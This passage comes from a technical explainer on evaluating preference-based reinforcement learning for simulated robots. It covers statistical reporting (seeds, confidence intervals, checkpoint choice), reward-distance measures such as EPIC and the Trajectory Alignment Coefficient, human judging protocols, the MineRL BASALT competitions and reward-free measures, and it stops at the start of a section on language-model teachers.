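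2. Train several more from comparisons, with the same algorithm and the same amount of simulation.
3. Run each finished policy for some fresh episodes, and either add up the hidden reward or count how many episodes pass the success test.
4. Divide the average score from step 2 by the average from step 1.

Lee and colleagues call this ratio the normalised return. In *B-Pref* they calculate it for several numbers of comparisons, because a method that needs 10,000 comparisons to reach 90 per cent is less useful than one that needs 1,000.

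The ratio depends on the baseline. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), PEBBLE scored 0.85 on a walking task with 1,000 error-free scripted answers, while an older method based on PPO scored 1.0. PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, so if each ratio uses the method's own algorithm as the baseline, the PPO robot could have the higher ratio and still walk worse.

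The zero point matters too. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trained Hoppers on rewards fitted to human ratings. The returns averaged 991 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 1,011 with a new loss, compared with 2,540 for the true reward. The new loss therefore reaches 40 per cent of the yardstick. But subtracting the 1,000 or so points that a Hopper gets for standing still leaves less than 1 per cent:

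$$\frac{1011 - 1000}{2540 - 1000} = 0.7\%$$

So "40 per cent" makes the result sound much better than it is.

### What three seeds can show

REC, the method Merk and colleagues used for their drones, scored an average of 815 on the Control Suite's walking task over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 43. The average is 88 per cent of the 931 scored by training on the true reward.

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is $43.3/\sqrt{3} = 25$ points. With three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors, or 108 points, either side of the average. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 707 to 923, or 76 to 99 per cent of the yardstick.

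Many papers multiply by 1.96 instead, as in the formula given by *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026). That number is right for large samples. With three runs it is far too small, because three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The table shows the interval for different numbers of seeds if the standard deviation stayed at 43.3:

| Seeds | Standard error | 95% interval | Interval using 1.96 |
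|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 25 | ±108 | ±49 |
| 5 | 19 | ±54 | ±38 |
| 10 | 14 | ±31 | ±27 |
| 20 | 10 | ±20 | ±19 |

REC without its restarts scored 829, 14 points more than the full method. The 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about 100 points in favour of the full method to 130 against it, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Measuring a 14-point difference reliably would take nearly 100 runs of each. Even the full method's 96-point lead over ordinary preference learning is statistically borderline.

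The gap between 815 and 931 is more convincing. The two intervals overlap slightly (707 to 923 and 901 to 961), but the interval for the difference is roughly 20 to 210 points, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove two methods are equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends calculating an interval for the difference in such cases.

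Learning curves usually have a shaded band, whose meaning varies between papers. For REC's three runs, the band would extend 43 points either way if it showed the standard deviation, 25 if it showed the standard error and 108 if it showed the confidence interval. Merk and colleagues use the standard deviation, which is useful for estimating how much the score might vary when training a single robot. It doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows, so it is the wrong band for deciding which method is better on average.

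Extra test episodes can't make up for having too few independent training runs. In part of their study, Muslimani and colleagues tested five saved versions of the policy from each of five training runs, for five episodes each. That makes 125 episodes but only five independent runs. If one run went wrong early in training, all 25 of its episodes will probably score poorly.

### Best checkpoint or last

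Experimenters save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. REC's 815 is the highest evaluation score during training, and the 931 is also a peak. Peaks tend to overstate a policy's real average. Suppose that average stays at 800 throughout training, and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 30. The best of 20 evaluations will be about 856. Reporting the peak helps a method with erratic scores more than one with steady scores.

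One remedy is to retest the chosen checkpoint. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Knowledge for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) picks the best checkpoint from evaluations during training, then scores it on 1,000 new episodes with different starting positions and targets. Another remedy is to average results instead of choosing a checkpoint. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages each run's return over the last 10 per cent of training.

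A fresh test corrects for lucky evaluations, but choosing a checkpoint by hidden return still gives the method information it wouldn't have on a new task. Researchers could instead choose by the learned reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices in systems where a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing the results. Only four clearly helped, and one was keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under the reward that had trained it. This is the fairest way to choose a checkpoint automatically, although a policy that exploits a flaw in the learned reward will also score well under that reward.

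### Averaging over tasks

A single average over many tasks can depend heavily on one of them. Suppose eight runs across several tasks have normalised returns of 5, 60, 70, 76, 80, 90, 95 and 300 per cent. The mean is 97 per cent, close to the 100 per cent that represents training on the true reward, even though seven of the eight runs fell short of 100. The 300 might come from a task where training on the true reward went badly, leaving a very small score to divide by.

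The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it is the average of 70, 76, 80 and 90, or 79 per cent. The median is 78, but it uses only the middle scores and so varies more from one experiment to the next. Agarwal and colleagues showed this by repeatedly drawing small sets of runs from a pool of 100. The median was still very uncertain with 50 runs, while the interquartile mean had much narrower intervals. Many published medians came from five or ten runs, and some were far above or below the median of the larger pool.

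They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the size of the improvement, rather than using a test that only classifies a result as significant or not. The intervals usually come from bootstrapping, in which a program draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. With three runs of a single task, there are only ten different sets to draw, and no result can fall outside the range of the original scores, so bootstrapping doesn't make up for having too few seeds.

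The interquartile mean also leaves out the worst quarter of the runs, which may matter most for a robot. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes the performance profile, which includes every run by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, seven of the eight runs score above 50 per cent, but only one scores above 100 per cent.

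A sensible minimum for a preference-learning paper is to run ten seeds per task, decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint to score, and report every run's score and an uncertainty interval for the difference between methods. Any overall average should come with a table of scores for each task.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

A robot's score on the hidden reward depends on both the learned reward and the training algorithm. A good learned reward can therefore score low because the algorithm failed to maximise it, while a bad one can score high by luck.

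Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a flawed reward that happened to train good policies. A robot on a grid earned a point for covering a green goal square. The fitted reward instead gave a point whenever no goal was visible, which is the case when the robot is standing on the goal. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the fitted reward still gave nearly a full point. Policies trained on it still scored almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even on a new grid with two goals. The flaw would matter if the robot found a way to remove the goals.

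*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing a learned reward directly with the true one. Its distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, because neither affects which policy is best. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The robot gains extra reward for entering a state with high $\Phi$ and loses that reward on leaving.

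The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping from each reward by calculating
$$C = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$
where $m(s)$ is the average reward for a step from state $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states.
2. Work out $C$ for both rewards on a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to the next.
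3. Find the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of numbers. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose a robot is either fallen or standing, and the hidden reward gives 1 point for each step that ends with it standing. Reward A is the hidden reward plus shaping, with $\Phi = 2$ for standing and 0 for fallen. Reward B gives 1 point only for getting up. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and all four transitions are equally common.

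| Transition | Hidden | A | B | Hidden, step 1 | A, step 1 | B, step 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays down | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Gets up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Falls | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Stays up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Under A, the average reward is 1 for a step that starts fallen, −1 for a step that starts standing, and 0 overall. The adjusted value for getting up is therefore $2 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 1 - 0 = 0.5$. After step 1, A matches the hidden reward exactly, so its distance is 0. B has a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53. In the original columns, B looks closer to the hidden reward than A does because it differs in only one row, but a robot trained on B would earn the most reward by repeatedly falling over and getting up.

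### Why a close reward can train a bad policy

EPIC distance depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a MuJoCo maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. They also designed a reward called Mirage to produce a misleading EPIC distance. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward on two samples of transitions, and the true return of policies trained on that reward (higher is better).

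| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | Return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to scripted comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the two learned rewards, the distance predicted the return well, even in a maze they hadn't been trained on. On a sample of random movement, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than either of them, yet it trained the worst policy. With expert movement alone, its distance was below 0.0001, because the expert never went near the false goal. Mixing the two kinds of movement exposed the problem. On a harder task, nobody knows in advance where a learned reward has false goals, and they may first show up when a policy is trained on it.

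Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much return the robot can lose, provided the sample covers the transitions that the best policies make. For a finite number of states and actions, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the distance, $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward in the sample, and $K$ is at least 1 and grows as the coverage gets worse. Earning a reward of typical size at every step for ever would be worth $\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$. At a distance of 0.07, the limit is already 1.12 times that, so it rules out very little.

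Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this guarantee covers only the best policies, which real training often fails to reach. Their family of distances limits the loss for any pair of policies and also guarantees that a large distance reflects a real difference in the worst case. The distances do this by accounting for how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC deliberately ignores. *STARC* reports that they can track the worst-case loss much more closely than EPIC does, though *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the advantage of the best versions as marginal.

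Researchers still use EPIC, with mixed results. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, adjusted rewards from a vision-language model and measured the EPIC distance before and after. The distance fell on all four tasks, for example from 0.43 to 0.28 on pole balancing and from 0.34 to 0.31 on a reaching task, and the adjusted rewards also trained better policies.

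In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, however, the distance barely predicted the rank of the benchmark score, with a correlation of −0.08 on ten Meta-World tasks and +0.08 on four MuJoCo tasks. The sample may partly explain this, because it came from competent policies and so had the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage. Most of the rewards were also about equally far from the true one, which left little variation in distance to correlate with the scores. And each policy had only a million steps to learn, so a reward that was easy to learn from could produce a higher score than one closer to the true reward.

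### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC needs a true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, needs only a person's rankings. It checks how often a reward puts two trajectories (recorded runs) in the same order as the person:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

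In their example, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who crashes one time in ten averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ points, so risky driving scores higher than staying parked. A person would probably rank them the other way round. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

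In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between two rewards for a small grid task. They picked the one that trained better policies 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient and 65 per cent without it. The "expert" ranking in that study came from the task's own score. For the 2026 study, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips by eye, and another 11 practitioners set the reward's eight weights. Policies landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when people could see the coefficient and 20 per cent when they couldn't. Each group had only five or six people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points.

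Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss, which is the new loss in the Hopper experiment. This loss replaces each agree-or-disagree count with a smooth curve that levels off, so a few pairs that the reward gets badly wrong can't dominate the fit. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used it to fit a reward to comparisons that favoured shorter lap times. Policies trained on that reward averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for the ordinary loss.

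Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient as their main result. They train no policies on the learned rewards, because training on their long tasks takes a lot of compute and finding the best policy is impractical. Instead, they compare each learned reward with the true reward on 500 recorded trajectories. On one insulin-dosing goal, their method scored 0.85, against 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly.

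A reward can have a high coefficient despite a disastrous mistake, because every pair counts equally. Suppose a reward ranks 100 trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its coefficient is 0.96. Training a policy on that reward would push it towards the worst behaviour in the set. So anyone using the coefficient should also check the trajectories that the reward ranks highest.

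### What a hidden reward can't show

With a scripted teacher, the same formula provides both the training labels and the final score. A normalised return of 100 per cent shows that the method recovered that formula, or another one that trains equally good policies, but not that a person would be satisfied with the robot. *PEBBLE* reports a Walker that got the maximum score on one leg, and that robot would pass this test.

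Human ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggest that the problem varies by task. Two of the researchers watched clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Nine of the HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

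Human labels avoid the circularity of scoring a robot against the same reward that generated its labels, but they make a low score ambiguous. The Hoppers that averaged 1,011 may have learned badly, or the people who rated the clips may have cared about something other than forward speed. Results with scripted labels also don't always hold with human labels. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the established methods did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

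The test also can't be used for the tasks that most need preference learning. Michaud and colleagues make this objection to EPIC, pointing out that people learn rewards because they can't write them, so there is usually nothing to compare the learned reward with. This affects which tasks researchers study. Koussios and colleagues left out a humanoid task used in earlier work because it had no well-defined true reward and would have required people to judge success.

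Defenders reply that a hidden reward makes comparisons between algorithms quick to run and easy to repeat. A script can answer the questions for a hundred training runs almost instantly, and its answers are equally reliable for every method. Another laboratory can use the same script years later, when the original annotators may be unavailable or may have changed their minds.

For tasks without a known true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reward to a very large set of human data and using it to judge methods that learn from less data. If this stand-in is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\varepsilon$. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true reward.

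The defence is convincing when the goal is to rule methods out, since a method that can't recover a simple known reward from 1,000 error-free answers is unlikely to do better with 1,000 human answers. The defence is weaker when the goal is to choose between methods that pass, because their ranking may change when people provide the labels.

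## Judging success when no reward exists

Calculating a return for a backflip or a drone's figure-8 requires the reward function that the experiment was meant to avoid writing, so a person has to look at the result and decide whether it succeeded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* stated the goal in words, had a person judge the behaviour, and published videos. Most later work on new movements does much the same.

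A video of a flip is good evidence that the policy can perform the movement at least once, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. A Hopper that lands half its flips, each independently of the last, would still land all five flips in about three of every 100 five-flip videos. Unless the researchers explain how they chose the clip, a viewer can't distinguish this Hopper from one that never falls.

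The 2017 researchers had also taught the robots they were judging. After an hour of choosing the better of two bad flips, a teacher may be easily pleased, or may have adjusted the goal to suit what the robot learned. The videos can't support a success rate or a claim that one method beats another, though none of this makes the 2017 backflip doubtful.

### A procedure for judging a flip

A more careful evaluation takes little extra work in a simulator:

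1. Before training, write down what counts as success. For example, the Hopper leaves the ground, turns once backwards, lands on its foot and stays up for a second.
2. Decide in advance which saved version of the policy to test, such as the last one.
3. Start every method from the same set of new starting states, and pick the episodes to judge at random.
4. Record all the clips with the same cameras, at the same speed and length.
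5. Remove the methods' names and shuffle the clips.
6. Have at least two people who didn't teach the robot judge the clips separately.
7. Publish the clips, the counts and the cases on which the evaluators disagreed.

Defining success is harder than it looks. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the criterion and somebody else apply it, since a second person is more likely to notice what it leaves out. For a flip, the criterion should specify how to judge stumbles and landings on the knee.

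Some clips will be unclear anyway. In *F4R* (2026), a project on robots that learn from their failures, an evaluator who didn't know which method was running counted ambiguous outcomes as failures. This rule is sensible if the researchers adopt it beforehand, but reporting the unclear clips separately is better. If 17 flips clearly succeed, one fails and two are unclear, readers can see that the success rate is between 85 and 95 per cent.

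Starting states can change the result more than the choice of method does. A policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues folded a shirt in 13 of 20 runs, but after the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. A simulator largely avoids this problem, as long as every method runs in the same software version.

The right camera views depend on the robot. A side view shows all of the two-dimensional Hopper's movement, but a drone that seems from the side to be flying a neat loop could be drifting towards the camera. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator's judgments depended on the viewpoint, and that people can't see quantities such as energy use. A second view helps reveal the drift, but energy use has to be measured.

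Even when the methods' names are hidden, an evaluator may learn to recognise a method from its style. This matters less if the evaluators don't know which method the researchers hope will perform best.

### Counting, checklists and pairs

Evaluators can judge the clips in three main ways:

| Format | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count completions | A movement with a clear end, such as a flip | Treats a near miss and a total failure alike |
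| Fill in a checklist | A task with several stages or requirements | Takes longer, and someone has to choose the items |
| Compare methods in pairs | Style, or tasks that no method completes | Gives a ranking without showing whether any method is good |

Counting is the obvious way to judge success at a flip. Most readers will want to know the count, and other laboratories can compare it with their own if they use the same criterion.

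A checklist shows where a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that had to flip a pancake and serve it. It flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the whole task in only 4, because it had trouble picking the pancake up afterwards. A checklist can also show that policies with similar scores need different fixes. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. In six of its seven failures, the first policy didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too soon. The second always picked the bar up, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

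In a simulator, a program can fill in some of the checklist because it can read the robot's exact state. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how measurements change over time. A rule might require the Hopper's torso to stay within 0.3 radians of upright for a second after landing. The program also reports the margin, so if the largest tilt is 0.25 radians, the Hopper passes by 0.05. People can then concentrate on the items that are hard to program, such as whether the flip looks controlled.

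Pairwise comparison suits questions such as which of two drones flies more gracefully. To rank several methods, a program can fit the same Bradley–Terry formula used for a learned reward, but with one number per method instead of a neural network. If method A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with method B, the gap between their numbers is $\ln(64/36) = 0.58$. If B beats C by the same margin, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time. Asking people to compare A with C tests whether a single scale fits their choices. But a method can top this ranking without landing a flip, so evaluators also need to count successes.

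### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a Hopper lands 17 of 20 flips. Its observed success rate is 85 per cent, but 20 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With $\hat p = 0.85$ and $n = 20$, this gives $0.79 \pm 0.15$, or about 64 to 95 per cent. (The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit above 100 per cent.) With 85 landings in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to 77 to 91 per cent. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials.

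A second Hopper that lands 14 of 20 has an interval of 48 to 85 per cent, so these results are weak evidence that the first is better. To plan a comparison between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, a researcher can use

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 85 and 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 120 attempts per policy. With only 20 each, the test would detect the difference roughly one time in five. Separating 70 per cent from 60 by the same standard takes about 356 attempts each, according to *Physical AI*.

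There is little excuse for judging a simulated flip on only 20 attempts. Running 240 could take days on a real robot, but it is easy in a simulator, and a person could watch 240 eight-second episodes in 32 minutes.

The attempts have to be independent, though. The 2017 Hopper flips repeatedly, and a bad landing can spoil the next take-off, so 20 flips in one episode provide less information than one flip in each of 20 episodes. Testing one policy many times also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Mulligan* (2026), which presents a method for choosing what data to collect on a robot, notes this limitation in the intervals for its real-world policies, since each policy came from a single training run.

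Starting both policies from the same states makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose both policies attempt a flip from the same 100 states. Both land from 65 states and both fail from 10. The first alone lands from 20, and the second alone from 5. Their success rates are 85 and 70 per cent, but only the 25 states with different outcomes help show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. A test that ignores the pairing gives a probability of 1.1 per cent. *Mulligan* uses McNemar's test, which is a paired test of this kind.

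Researchers can also save trials by stopping early. If they check the result after every clip and stop when it first looks significant, they will get too many false winners, but sequential tests correct for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to graded scores, which can save even more. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, a gap that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with a continuous score. However, a graded score can measure something other than how often a policy succeeds. The pancake policy would get a lot of partial credit but would rarely finish the task.

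### Measuring agreement

If two evaluators disagree about many of the clips, the success rate depends on whom the researchers asked. The simplest measure is the share of clips on which they agree, but two people who guessed at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

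Merk and colleagues' drone experiment provides the numbers for a worked example, although it compares a person with a written reward instead of two people. After removing 76 ties, they had 924 pairs of clips:

| | Annotator picked the first clip | Annotator picked the second clip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward favoured the first clip | 323 | 167 |
| Reward favoured the second clip | 196 | 238 |

The two agreed on $323 + 238 = 561$ pairs, or 60.7 per cent. The reward favoured the first clip 53.0 per cent of the time and the annotator picked it 56.2 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is

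$$p_e = 0.530 \times 0.562 + 0.470 \times 0.438 = 0.504$$

Kappa is therefore $(0.607 - 0.504)/(1 - 0.504) = 0.21$, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With this many pairs, the agreement is clearly better than chance, but it is low for two measures meant for the same manoeuvre.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the written reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. The annotator had written that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement, but inconsistent answers might. Showing the annotator the same pairs twice would have helped to distinguish inconsistency from an incomplete reward, but nobody did this. If the reward captured the annotator's preferences perfectly and every mismatch were a random slip, the annotator would give the same answer both times on at most about 61 per cent of pairs. A figure of 90 per cent would mean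 that the reward does miss something. The choice of pairs may also have lowered the agreement, because the system deliberately selected some on which its reward networks disagreed.

The annotator's choices show what one informed person prefers, but not whether other people would prefer the same flights. Merk and colleagues leave the question of whether independent evaluators agree to future work.

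Kappa can mislead when nearly every clip gets the same answer. If two evaluators each pass 19 of 20 flips and each fail a different one, they agree on 90 per cent of the clips, yet kappa is −0.05. This is because two people who pass almost everything would agree that often by chance. Publishing the full table of answers lets readers see where the evaluators disagreed. The evaluators can discuss the disputed clips, as long as the researchers also report the original answers.

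### The BASALT competitions

The fullest test of human judging without a reward comes not from robotics but from Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed four tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score with a program: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen and put animals in it, and build a house that matches its village. Teams could train their agents by almost any method. People who had read the task description then watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point and chose the better one.

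The organisers ranked the agents with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games. Like chess ratings, it raises an agent's score after a win and lowers it after a loss. It also tracks how uncertain each score is, so a new agent's score changes quickly and an established one's changes slowly. The system used this uncertainty to choose the next pair, favouring matches whose results would be most informative. To combine the tasks, the organisers rescaled each agent's score $x$ as

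$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' scores on that task. Without the minimum of 1, tiny differences on a task that everyone failed could have decided the winner.

Judging the first competition, in 2021, took thousands of comparisons. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the fourth averaged 0.05. They think another round of judging might reorder the top three. The winner's average came almost entirely from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81, and it scored close to zero on the other three tasks.

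*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, which collected 3,049 usable judgments from 65 online workers. The workers had to pass a test on Minecraft and justify each choice in writing. The organisers removed 417 poor answers and found the written reasons very helpful for spotting them. Draws fell from 80 per cent of answers in 2021 to between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from contractors to online workers, so the cause isn't clear.

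A score in one of these rankings is meaningful only relative to the other agents compared, so we can't tell from the 2021 winner's 0.67 and the 2022 winner's 0.73 whether agents improved. The 2022 organisers made their scores easier to interpret by including two human experts, who scored 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that acted at random, which scored −1.35. The best program was well above random and far below both experts. A study of flips could similarly include a random policy and a flip copied from a good animation.

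The judges also answered specific questions, such as whether the player had made a waterfall and which player had chosen the better place for it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, *BEDD*, from these judgments and found that the winning agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A simple success count would not have shown these differences in quality. The researchers recommend checking that the random agent scores poorly on every question except the one about harm to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing may also do no damage.

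Judges took about five minutes per comparison on average, and the 2022 judgments cost $14,849, or nearly $5 each. A flip lasts a second or two, so comparing flips should cost much less. To save money, the organisers of the 2021 contest used volunteers' comparisons for a public leaderboard, but there were too few, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Shah and colleagues recommend making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it, and allowing three months for the final evaluation.

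The results were also disappointing for preference learning. The 2022 winner combined hand-written scripts with networks that recognised objects such as caves and animals. Two teams that worked on learning from comparisons scored −0.36 and −0.38, about level with the −0.32 of a simple baseline that copied human players. In 2021, the third-placed team trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks. Training on that reward produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out of its entry. The preference labels came from simple rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to an agent's, and real human answers might have worked better. Still, judging success requires watching the trained agent, even when the reward model predicts preferences accurately.

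### Measures that need no judge

Some researchers have looked for measures of behaviour that need neither a reward nor a person. (Language and vision models can also evaluate behaviour, but they judge it against a stated goal.) Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested three such measures on recordings of seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and Minecraft, about 2.1 billion steps in total. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain estimates how much the agent's experience reveals about how the game works, and empowerment measures how strongly its actions affect what it sees next.

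They compared each measure with the game's reward and with similarity to human players. To calculate similarity, they shrank every image to an 8-by-8 grid with four brightness levels. They then divided the number of distinct images that both the agent and the humans had seen by the number that either had seen. If the agent saw 150 images and the humans saw 100, with 50 in common, the similarity would be $50/200 = 0.25$.

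| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy therefore tracked human similarity better than the game's own reward did. Matusch and colleagues suggest that such measures could help evaluate agents without rewards or human demonstrations. But their definition of similarity counts only which images appear, ignoring their order and the player's actions. An agent that explores widely will tend to see more of what people saw, whether or not it plays like a person. The 26 combinations of agent and game also included agents that acted at random or did nothing, and distinguishing those from trained agents is easier than ranking two competent ones.

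The correlation with reward may not extend to robots either. Shah and colleagues note that in many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well. A Hopper in a simulator with fixed-length episodes faces no similar pressure to learn a backflip.

For a named task, these measures can give the wrong robot a higher score. A Hopper that repeats one clean backflip passes through the same few poses. If it spends equal time in 4 distinguishable poses, its entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. A Hopper that flails through 16 poses equally often scores $\ln 16 = 2.77$, twice as much, without completing a flip. The calculation also doesn't take into account whether the goal is a backflip or a front flip. An experimenter can still use a very low score as a sign that a robot has stopped moving. Milani and colleagues suggest using simple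 counts of movement and building actions in Minecraft in a similar way during training. They warn against training agents to maximise these counts, because an agent could easily raise them without doing the task.

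## Using language and vision models as teachers and evaluators

A language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) accepts written instructions, so unlike input entropy, it can take the goal into account. A vision-language model also accepts pictures or video. Either could replace the person who compares clips during training or the person who judges the finished robot.

Researchers use language and vision models to train simulated robots in three ways. The model can compare two clips, as a human teacher would, and a program then fits a reward function to the model's choices. It can write the reward function as code, which people improve by choosing between videos of the results. Or it can score a single video, and the robot trains directly on that score.

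### A backflip taught from tables of numbers

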